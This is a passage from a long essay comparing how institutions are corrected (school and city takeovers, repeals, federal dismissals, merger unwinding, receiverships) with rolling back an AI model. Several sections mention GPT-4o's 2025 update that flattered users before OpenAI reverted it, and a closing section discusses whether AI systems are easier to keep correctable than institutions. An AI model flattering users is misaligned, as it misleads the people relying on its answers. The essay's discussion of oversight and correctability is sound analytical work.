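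Supporters reply that local government had already failed the people it was supposed to represent. New Orleans had an elected school board while its superintendents were lasting an average of 11 months, and Detroit's voters could not fix their street lights by changing mayors. Children can't vote, and poor families can't easily move to a better district. The governor who appoints a manager is also elected, though mostly by people who live elsewhere.

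This reply is strongest where local government has nearly stopped working and the state has a specific remedy. Detroit needed to reduce its debts, and Orr did that in under two years and left. The reply is weaker for Houston, which had a B rating, and for takeovers justified only by test scores, because on average those scores don't improve. In a Houston Chronicle article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Checking in on HISD’s status*, Bob Sanborn, who runs a Texas children's advocacy group, credits Houston's takeover with "really nice results" but would still prefer an elected board that chooses its own superintendent.

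Flint shows a practical drawback of removing elected officials, because they may notice a mistake sooner than a manager who doesn't answer to voters. The council had supported the new pipeline, and state environmental officials might have given the same bad advice to an elected mayor. But when residents complained, the council voted to switch back seven months before the state did, though it no longer had the power to act.

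## Why an institution has no saved state to return to

When Flint went back to Detroit's water, its pipes had already lost their protective crust. Most institutions undergo similar but less visible changes. A government can repeal a rule or cancel a round of dismissals, but the staff, habits and outside arrangements it had before have changed in the meantime, and nobody has a copy of the old ones.

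### What a complete copy would contain

Suppose officials want to save a copy of a tax office as it is today, so that they can restore it if a reorganization goes badly. The copy would need at least eight parts.

| Part | Can officials store it? | Can they restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Yes, as text | Yes, by a new vote or order |
| Money | Partly, in a reserve fund | The amount, but not what the office has already spent |
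| Records | Yes | Yes, but the old copy lacks everything since |
| Staff | No | Only people who agree to return |
| Tacit skills | Very little | Slowly, through practice |
| Working relationships | No | Only by working together again |
| Contracts | The wording | Only if the other side agrees, perhaps at a higher price |
| Outsiders' expectations | No | Only through years of reliable behaviour |

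An exact restoration of the records would be a mistake, because the office would lose track of a year's tax payments.

A tacit skill is one that a person can use but can't fully explain. The US nuclear weapons programme lost such a skill. In the 1980s it made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for a submarine-launched warhead, and then stopped. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that when the programme needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process survived and nearly all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The problem cost about $69 million and delayed work on the warhead by at least a year. Scientists at Los Alamos later found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the modern process removed. The original makers couldn't have recorded this because they didn't know the impurity mattered.

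A manual contains only what its author knew and thought worth writing down. A checkpoint avoids this problem because it copies all of a model's weights, including patterns that its developers don't understand.

### The difference in symbols

Rolling back an AI model resets its weights to the values saved in an earlier checkpoint, whatever happened in between.

For an institution, let u(t) be its rules in year t, and let x(t) be everything else in the table, from cash to reputation. Then

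x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

An institution's staff, money and habits in one year, together with that year's rules, determine its staff, money and habits the next year. Suppose a reform replaces the old rules, and the legislature repeals it some years later. The repeal restores the old rules but leaves the staff, money and habits as they had become under the reform.

What happens next depends on f. In the simplest case, the old rules multiply the gap between the institution and where it would otherwise have been by a constant a each year. With a = 0.8, a gap of 100 shrinks to about 33 in five years, much as the crust in Flint's pipes slowly formed again. With a = 1, the gap never closes, as when a city sells a park and the buyer builds on it. With a = 1.1, the gap grows to about 161 in the same time. This could happen to a school district that loses pupils, then the funding that came with them,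 and then more pupils as its services get worse.

A government that wants to restore the old x quickly can also choose rules other than u₀. For example, to get its former staff back, an agency may have to offer them more than it paid before, so a new pay rule can restore the old x faster than u₀ would.

### A hypothetical agency

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff with an average of 10 years' service. It dismisses 300 of them, who also average 10 years, and reverses the decision a year later. Half of the 300 come back, and newcomers fill the other 150 posts. Nobody else leaves during the year.

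| Group | People | Average years of service | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed throughout | 700 | 11 | 7,700 |
| Came back | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Newcomers | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole agency | 1,000 | | 9,200 |

Every post is full, but the agency's staff have 1,800 fewer years of combined experience than the 11,000 it would have had without the dismissals, a loss of about 16 percent.

If 8 percent of staff leave each year and newcomers replace them, the gap shrinks by 8 percent a year, because some of the missing people would have left anyway. At that rate, it would halve in about eight years.

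The agency has lost a larger share of its working relationships than of its experience. It still has 850 of its original 1,000 people. If the losses fell at random, about 72 percent of working pairs (0.85²) and 44 percent of five-person teams (0.85⁵) would still be intact.

The damage depends on whom the agency dismisses. If all 300 had only one year's service, the agency would be missing 450 years of experience, or about 4 percent, though it would also have lost some of the people it was training to replace those who retire. Years of service are only a rough measure, because the people who stay away may be the ones other employers most wanted, and some newcomers may know things the agency needed to learn.

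### Where an organization keeps its knowledge

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) why files can't hold everything an organization knows. Much of its knowledge consists of routines, regular patterns of work such as processing a refund or inspecting a boiler. Each person needs to know only their own part of a routine and the signal to begin it, such as a form arriving from another office. Nelson and Winter wrote that organizations "remember by doing," meaning that routines survive because people keep performing them.

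They also described a routine as a truce. Managers and workers disagree about how hard people should work and who gets to decide what, and the existing routine is a settlement they have learned to live with. Mass dismissals can end that truce, and inviting people back doesn't restore it. A routine is also harder to copy after a shutdown, because staff no longer have a working original to consult.

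In *Organizational Memory* (1991), management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson located this memory in an organization's members, culture, procedures, structure of roles and workplace layout, and in outside archives such as former employees and the press. Dismissals alone leave many of these in place. A new inspector can still learn from an experienced one, and a manager can phone someone who used to do the job. A reorganization that dismisses staff, merges departments and closes offices damages several kinds of memory at once.

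*Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard's study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, measures how fast such knowledge can fade. Workers usually need fewer hours per plane as they build more of them, but after Lockheed cut production sharply in the 1970s, later planes took more labour than some earlier ones had. Benkard estimated that the company's production experience lost nearly 40 percent of its value each year. Building an airliner involves thousands of manual tasks, so the staff of a tax office may lose their knowledge more slowly. Still, the estimate suggests that a year's interruption can do real damage even where most of the drawings and equipment remain.

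### Policies that create their own supporters

In the formula, officials can set the rules freely. In a democracy, however, the people who choose next year's rules are part of x, and a policy can change what they want. The political scientist Paul Pierson made this argument in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives some people money, jobs or rights, and a reason to organize in its defence. It also leads them to make commitments that would be expensive to reverse, such as buying a house in a suburb because a new motorway serves it.

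Pensions show how a policy becomes harder to undo with time. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson compared the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both wanted a smaller welfare state. Thatcher's government cut Britain's earnings-related state pension heavily in 1986, when the scheme was only eight years old and few pensioners yet depended on it. Reagan could not shrink American Social Security nearly as much, which dated from 1935 and had tens of millions of beneficiaries. A mature scheme that uses today's contributions to pay today's pensions is also hard to replace with personal savings, because one generation would have to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own.

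Some policies are repealed before they win enough supporters. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare's protection against the cost of serious illness, and it repealed most of the law 17 months later. Many older people had to pay a new surcharge before most of the benefits began, so the law gained opponents before it had many beneficiaries. A legislature could in principle keep a reform reversible by deliberately introducing its costs before its benefits, but few politicians will do that.

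### What a repeal does to the law

The text of a law is the easiest part of an institution to store, but even that doesn't come back automatically. Suppose a legislature passes an Act, repeals it, and later repeals the repeal. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that the original law would then revive without any special words. But under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of repealing act* (2024), section 108 of title 1, the original Act now remains repealed unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. Section 15 of Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978* (1978) has the same effect "unless words are added reviving it."

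These rules protect people from the sudden return of a law they reasonably thought was gone. They also require legislators who want the old law back to say so, and most change it when they do, as Oregon's did when they made drug possession a crime again.

In both countries, people generally remain liable for what they did under a law after it is repealed. The U.S. Code's *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), section 109, preserves any penalty or liability incurred under a law before its repeal, unless the repeal expressly cancels it. The same applies when a temporary law expires. Someone who illegally sold a newly made assault weapon in 2003 could therefore still be prosecuted after the federal ban expired in 2004.

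Under section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, repealing a law does not affect existing rights, debts and penalties, or anything people properly did under that law, unless Parliament shows a contrary intention. Investigations and lawsuits about them can still begin or continue. The same rules apply when a temporary law expires. Institutions are therefore irreversible partly by design. A couple could not rely on a law to marry if their marriage might disappear with it.

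Courts can come closer than legislatures to a true reversal, because a judge can find that a decision was never lawful. In the United States, a court that finds a federal agency's action unlawful normally sets it aside and returns everyone to their earlier position.

### The federal staff dismissed in 2025

In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's central personnel office, told agencies to dismiss most of their probationary employees, who had usually been in their jobs for a year or two at most. Agencies dismissed 25,406 of them in less than a month. In September the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ruled that the office had no power to order this and that the dismissal letters falsely blamed the employees' performance. The judge also explained why he could not put things back as they were.

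Judge William Alsup wrote that he would ordinarily have returned the fired employees to their posts. In March he had ordered six agencies to reinstate 17,000 employees, but the Supreme Court paused that order in April, as the reporter Nate Raymond noted. By September Alsup expected the Supreme Court to overrule any reinstatement. He also thought too much had changed, because many of the employees had found other work and many of their posts no longer existed. He instead ordered agencies to correct the employees' personnel files and send each person a letter stating that they were not fired for poor performance. The government appealed.

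Jessie Beck, a fisheries biologist who had lost her job, disputed the judge's view of the staff, telling a reporter that she and many others would return immediately (Connecticut Public, *A judge ruled their firings were illegal*, 2025). One person's account can't establish how many would have accepted reinstatement, but the judge gave no count either. The Supreme Court's position was probably the more important obstacle, since a court with the power to reinstate people could have asked them whether they wanted to return.

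Some agencies had reversed their dismissals sooner. The National Science Foundation dismissed its probationary staff on 18 February and rehired nearly all of them on 3 March, according to an earlier order in the case on FindLaw.

The fastest reversal was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. It dismissed staff on Thursday 13 February and withdrew most of the dismissals by late Friday. Anonymous officials put the number dismissed at up to 350, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers* (2025). A week later, the agency wrote to a senator that it had issued 177 notices and withdrawn 150 (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025).

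Even after one day, the agency had trouble reversing the dismissals. *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that the dismissed staff had lost their work email accounts and that officials didn't have personal contact details for some of them. Some also hesitated to return to an employer that had just dismissed them. In *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work* (Salem, 2025), the agency's acting head said that by 25 February it had reached everyone and all of them were back at work.

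Even so, the agency was not quite as it had been. By 20 February, 153 employees had asked to leave under a government-wide resignation offer. The agency could exempt whole categories of job from the offer, but it couldn't refuse individual requests. The offer predated the dismissals, so these requests don't measure the harm the dismissals did, but they show how an agency can cancel dismissals and still lose staff who choose to leave.

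The General Services Administration, which manages government offices, took about seven months to reverse its staff cuts. *These federal employees were purged by DOGE* (Goodman and Foley, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency asked hundreds of dismissed staff to return to work on 6 October. Some had still been paid while not working. In the meantime, the agency had sent landlords more than 800 lease cancellation notices and then withdrawn more than 480 of them. An unnamed official told Goodman and Foley that 131 leases had expired while the government was still in the buildings, exposing agencies to steep fees. Recalling the property managers could not make those landlords renew on the old terms.

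These cases suggest that the first days matter most, though the agencies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Nuclear specialists with security clearances, for example, may be more attached to their employer, or have fewer other places to work, than staff who manage office space.

### A merger undone after 12 years

Companies that merge also lose their earlier state. In 2012 the American door maker JELD-WEN bought CMI, one of its two main domestic competitors in doorskins, the moulded front and back sheets of a hollow door. The Justice Department reviewed the purchase and didn't challenge it. Steves and Sons, a Texas company that bought doorskins from JELD-WEN, sued in 2016, and a jury found in 2018 that the merger had harmed competition.

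Later that year, Judge Robert Payne ordered JELD-WEN to sell CMI's former factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania. An appeals court upheld the order in *Steves and Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021). JELD-WEN sold the factory to Woodgrain, another wood-products company, in January 2025 for about $115 million.

The sale restored a third competitor but not CMI. The factory had spent 12 years under JELD-WEN's management, and it went to a company that had not owned it before. That may be enough for competition law, which requires independent suppliers but not any particular one. But customers who overpaid during those 12 years could recover the money only by suing for damages. Most of the delay came before and during the litigation, when the two businesses had already merged.

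### Keeping two companies apart

A regulator can make a merger easier to undo by keeping the companies separate while it reviews the deal. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-testing company Grail for about $7 billion in August 2021, while the European Commission was still investigating the deal. That October the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, under independent management, and to continue funding it. In 2023 the Commission ordered Illumina to sell Grail, and Illumina, also under pressure from US regulators, spun it off in June 2024.

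Because the Commission's separation order had made Grail keep its own managers, staff and plans, Grail could leave Illumina as a working business less than three years after the purchase. The arrangement was expensive. Illumina had to fund a company that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it could not look for savings by combining the two businesses. In September 2024 the EU's highest court held that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger.

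### Furloughs, parallel systems and practice

A furlough sends employees home without ending their employment. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the nuclear security agency furloughed about 1,400 people, or 80 percent of its workforce, and kept 375 at work (Salem, 2025, *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open*). All its offices were open again by 13 November (Department of Energy, 2025). The interruption was much larger than the February dismissals, but the staff still had their jobs, so the agency did not have to persuade them to accept new ones.

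The law that ended the shutdown gave furloughed workers back pay and reversed the layoffs made during it, according to E&E News' *Feds go back to work*. At the nuclear agency, 1,400 people each received pay for about 18 working days when they did no work, or roughly 100 person-years in total. A furlough is therefore an expensive way to preserve an institution, and it works only as long as people can wait for their wages.

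An organization can also keep its old system running beside the new one until it knows the new one works. British law has a simple version of this. When an Act replaces an existing law, section 17 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* keeps the old law in force until the replacement begins. Running two payroll systems means entering every change twice and paying two sets of staff, but people keep practising the old routine, so the employer can return to it if the new system works badly.

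Canada's federal government did not keep the option of returning to its old pay system when it introduced Phoenix in 2016. It had already decided to replace about 1,200 pay advisers across its departments with a central office of about 550 people, and managers had cancelled a planned pilot. Phoenix then underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay tens of thousands of employees. The old system's advisers had largely dispersed, so the government had to repair Phoenix while people depended on it. The repairs soon cost more than the government had hoped to save.

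Archiving procedures is the least expensive option, but it also preserves the least. A returning clerk can look up which form to use, but written procedures go out of date as software and suppliers change, and Fogbank's makers could not have archived a step they didn't know about. Regular practice preserves more. Carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings of Japan's Ise shrine about every 20 years for roughly 1,300 years, with some interruptions, and young carpenters learn by working beside people who helped with the previous rebuilding. The most recent rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen.

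## Why institutional correction is slower and rarer

OpenAI released a faulty version of GPT-4o, noticed the fault and restored the old version in about five days. California's prison medical receivership has lasted more than 20 years. This is partly because an institution has no saved state to restore, so a receiver has to build a working system. Years can also pass before anyone starts to repair an institution.

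### Where the time goes

A correction has four stages: detecting the fault, deciding to act, carrying out the decision and verifying that it worked.

| Correction | Detecting | Deciding | Carrying out | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About three days from the start of the release | Less than a day | About 24 hours | Little to check, because users already knew the old version |
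| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Supervisors found some weaknesses more than a year before the failure | Two days after the bank announced its loss | Three days to a bridge bank, 17 to a new owner | Accounts worked at once, but the final cost was still open in 2026 |
| Spirit Airlines' first Chapter 11 case | Years of losses from 2020 | Ten months after a judge blocked its merger | About four months | It filed again within six months |
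| Texas sunset review | Usually 12 years between reviews, then about 17 months of review | About four months in the legislature | Up to a year to wind down an agency | The next review, usually 12 years later |
| Oakland police decree | Unknown | About two and a half years from an officer's report to the settlement | Unfinished after 22 years | A one-year trial period that the court extended |
| California prison medical care | Unknown | Almost five years from the lawsuit to the receiver | More than 20 years so far | Inspections of each prison, then a year for the whole system |

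The slow stage of correction differs from case to case. For Silicon Valley Bank, it was the year or more before the failure, when supervisors could have forced the bank to fix its weaknesses. In Oakland and in California's prisons, making the changes and showing that they last has taken most of the time.

OpenAI also finished its rollback before it understood the fault, which it was still investigating on 2 May. A receiver, however, has to find out why nurses are leaving before he can persuade them to stay.

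These cases probably exaggerate the difference. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery in their own conversations, but a rare fault might have stayed hidden for months. Courts tend to take on institutions that have already resisted easier remedies.

### How rarely the tools are used

| Tool | Uses | Out of | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank receivership | 2 in 2025 | More than 4,300 banks | 1 in 2,200 a year |
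| Chapter 11 | 10,320 filings in the year to June 2026 | About 6 million firms with employees | 1 in 600 a year |
| Federal police reform agreement | 40 from 1994 to January 2017 | About 18,000 police agencies | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| State takeover of a school district | 139 over three decades | About 13,000 districts | 1 in 2,800 a year |
| Outright abolition under Texas's sunset law | 42 since 1977 | 603 reviews | 1 in 14 reviews |

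The rates vary a lot with the year and with what is counted. In 2010, after the financial crisis, 157 of roughly 8,000 American banks failed, or about 2 percent. Police agreements cover a small share of agencies but a much larger share of residents, because some of those agencies, including the Los Angeles department, are very large. The Chapter 11 rate is rough, because one company with many subsidiaries can account for dozens of filings.

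By comparison, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch and reversed one of them. One model is too small a sample to give a rate for the industry. The two figures also have different denominators, because the GPT-4o figure is a share of updates and the bank figure is a share of all banks, most of which make no major reversible change in a given year.

A remedy may be rare because few institutions need it. If only two banks were insolvent in 2025, two receiverships were enough. To judge whether a remedy is underused, we need to know what share of failing institutions are corrected. Nobody knows that share for police departments, because the Justice Department has investigated fewer than 100 of the 18,000 departments.

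### Do government agencies ever die?

Abolition is the most drastic way to correct a government agency, and political scientists have disagreed about how often it happens. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, looked at 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 27, or 15 percent, no longer existed by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59 percent, as *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly reports, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent. The annual rate of termination was about 0.3 percent for Kaufman's agencies and 3.8 percent for Lewis's.

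Much of the gap comes from which agencies each of them counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that the government founded and closed in between. If a government had 100 permanent agencies and created one more each year that lasted ten years, about 40 agencies would have died after 50 years, but all of the original 100 would remain. Kaufman also covered only the executive departments, not independent agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that he admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity."

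New agencies are especially likely to close. Boin and colleagues traced 63 bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and 54 percent lasted 12 years or less. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

Estimates of how often agencies end also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counts agencies that changed their name, location and function, even if many of the staff stayed on. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews other studies with broad definitions, two of which found that 58 and 71 percent of agencies ended within 23 years. Studies that count only complete disbandment find fewer endings.

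Abolishing an agency often leaves its work in place, as with the Texas Lottery Commission. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the Commission's remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines, which lost its funding the same year, came closer to ending completely, because most of its functions stopped and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months.

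An agency's closure doesn't show that somebody found a fault in it. Lewis found that an agency is more likely to close when its political opponents gain power, and the two parties often disagree about whether an agency has failed. In the early 1950s, both parties agreed that outsiders had improperly influenced loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, but Democrats wanted to reorganize it and Republicans wanted to abolish it. Party turnover can't explain every closure, though. In Boin and colleagues' data, a Democratic president and Congress closed 83 percent of the Roosevelt-era bodies that ended, although Democrats had created them.

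### Too few comparable units

It takes a long time to establish that a single institution has improved. In a city where police kill an average of five people a year, the yearly number varies a lot by chance. Suppose a court-monitored decree reduced these killings by 29 percent, the effect Goh estimated. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 32 years of data before the decree and another 32 after it. With ten such cities, they would need about three years before and three after, provided nothing else changed.

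A monitor can get quicker answers by counting more common events, such as complaints or uses of force, but the police control how those are recorded. A city that measures the right thing may wait decades for enough cases. OpenAI had enough users to avoid that wait in April 2025, since a test on 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users could have reached 5 million people, but its tests measured the wrong thing.

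### The right to a hearing

Institutional correction is slower partly because people have legal rights against sudden changes, which a model's weights don't have. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The Court weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far another procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that procedure would burden the government.

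This balance helps explain why a bank can be closed in a day but a police department's managers can't be removed that quickly. A hearing before a bank closed would prompt depositors to withdraw their money, so the owners can contest the closure only afterward. At most other institutions, delay does less obvious damage, so the hearing comes first. Each side can then present evidence, question the other's experts and appeal.

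### Many bodies that must agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart.

In a simple example, the House wants to set a spending programme at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the Senate wants 7, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own position. If the programme is now at 5, it can't move, because any change takes it further from what one of them wants. If it is at 9, both will agree to cut it. Adding a president who wants 5 makes no difference, because his position lies between theirs, but a president who wants 9 would block the cut. The spread of preferences can therefore matter more than the number of players. A sunset clause can matter more than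 either, because it changes what happens when they disagree.

Tsebelis tested the theory in a 1999 study of laws on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws. His theory concerns change of any kind, so the obstacles that keep a legislature from changing a failed policy can also keep it from adopting a bad one.

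OpenAI was the only veto player in the GPT-4o rollback, whereas Flint's council needed its emergency manager's consent to change the water.

### Officials who correct themselves

The people who run an institution often also control how it is corrected. They decide what to record, whom to promote and whether to admit a mistake. In California, for example, the organization that had treated the prisoners also reviewed their deaths.

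State legislators rarely impose term limits on themselves. The states are an unusually clear test of this because only some let voters propose laws directly. Between 1990 and 2000, 21 states limited how many terms their legislators could serve, 19 of them by ballot initiative. Legislators in Idaho and Utah later repealed their states' limits. Term limits may or may not improve a legislature.

OpenAI also judged its own model, and had a commercial reason to approve it. But GPT-4o played no part in the decision and could not change the test results or take legal action. When an institution's own managers have to carry out the remedy, it is much harder to keep the people making the correction separate from those being corrected.

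### Winners who don't know they will win

A reform that would benefit most people can still lose a vote. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know that they will each gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each expects (20 × 1 − 40 × 1)/60, a loss of one third, and votes against. The reform fails 60 to 40, although 60 people would have gained and the net gain would have been 20.

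The example follows Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Its voters are rational, don't mind risk and know exactly how many people will gain. A randomized trial that reported only the average effect would not change the vote, because the voters already know the average. To vote differently, they would need to know who will gain.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 10 people know they will gain 3, while 20 of the other 90 will gain 3 and 70 will lose half a unit. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.28, so everyone votes for it. The 70 losers then find out who they are and can repeal it. If voters reject a reform, however, nobody learns who would have gained or lost, and the next vote comes out the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this difference biases politics towards the status quo.

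Their model fits some well-known cases. Governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the change. All four governments were authoritarian and did not have to win a vote first. The cases are suggestive, but business owners could have changed their minds for other reasons.

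The winners could offer to compensate the losers. In the first example, if each of the 60 winners paid two thirds of their gain, the 40 losers would get back everything they lost. But once the reform has passed, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, so the losers have reason to distrust the offer.

Repeal may also be less likely than the model implies. In a comment on the paper, Ciccone (2004) argued that people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome. As a result, voters are less biased against adopting reforms and more biased against undoing them.

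People who know exactly what they will lose have the strongest reason to organize. Congress tried to close four agencies in the 1980s and 1990s and succeeded with three. The fourth, the National Endowment for the Arts, survived. *Policy Networks*, an article comparing the four agencies, attributes its survival to the resilient network of organizations around it.

### Acting when a mistake is permanent

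Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians who close an agency can't easily reverse the decision, and that a replacement is expensive. They need to be surer of a fault than somebody who can reverse a decision the next day.

Some of the delay in correcting institutions is sensible, because a mistaken correction can't be undone. Let D be the harm from leaving a real fault alone, C the harm from acting when there is no fault, and p the probability that the fault is real. Acting is worthwhile if pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C/(C + D). If an unnecessary rollback does 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected fault does 9, a developer should act once the probability of a fault exceeds 10 percent. If wrongly closing an agency does 27 units of harm and the fault still does 9, politicians should wait until the probability exceeds 75 percent.

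### What delay protects

Delay can also protect people from a government that is wrong about them. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. That person then had to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

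In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The government had removed the staff who used to check each case, which saved time, but it took years to return the money.

Other procedures slow a rollback to protect people who relied on the existing rule. In 2017 the US government moved to end a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the country illegally as children stay and work. The Supreme Court blocked the decision in 2020, holding that the government could end the programme but first had to consider that people had started degrees, careers and families because of it.

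This defence doesn't cover every delay. In California, almost five years passed between the prisoners' lawsuit and the appointment of a receiver, though the state had a fair chance to answer the charge long before then. If prisoners died needlessly throughout those years at the rate the judge found in 2005, the total was about 270.

### Institutions that follow their mandates

An institution that rarely needs correcting may be safer than one that can be corrected quickly. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, a 2025 post on how AI might help society coordinate, Raymond Douglas wrote that people are "less than perfect at making institutions corrigible," meaning open to correction. A reader cited the Federal Reserve in reply. Congress tells it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it broadly does so within legal and ethical limits. The reader argued that if an AI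 with the same powers behaved as well, people would consider the problem of controlling AI solved.

The reader thought Douglas was claiming that institutions are harder to control than AIs, but Douglas said he wasn't. The example does raise a fair objection to comparing GPT-4o with a prison system. A chatbot has far less power than a central bank, so its mistakes do less damage that a rollback can't undo.

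The Federal Reserve can also correct its policies without replacing its structure. It kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already far above its 2 percent target, and then raised them above 5 percent by mid-2023 without a judge or receiver stepping in. Inflation fell below 3 percent by the end of that year, though recovering supply chains also contributed. The Fed was less successful in supervising Silicon Valley Bank, which shows that it can carry out one mandate well and still do poorly at another.

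The same reader thought institutions might still be harder to control than AIs. Researchers can't inspect the brains of an institution's staff as they can a model's weights, and they have no equivalent of training to adjust the institution's behaviour in small steps.

### Refusing orders and reporting wrongdoing

Institutions are also made up of people who can object. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The third in line carried out the order, but the public reaction was so strong that a new prosecutor was in place within two weeks.

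Oakland's police decree began when Keith Batt, a new officer, reported the group he was training with after about two weeks on patrol in 2000. Juries never convicted the officers he accused, but the lawsuits that followed led to the settlement. Without his report, outsiders might have taken much longer to find out what the group was doing.

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so if one would follow a harmful order, the others probably would too, even if engineers give them different instructions. Employees differ in what they will tolerate, although many stay silent or leave the problem to others, as employees at General Motors did with its defective ignition switch.
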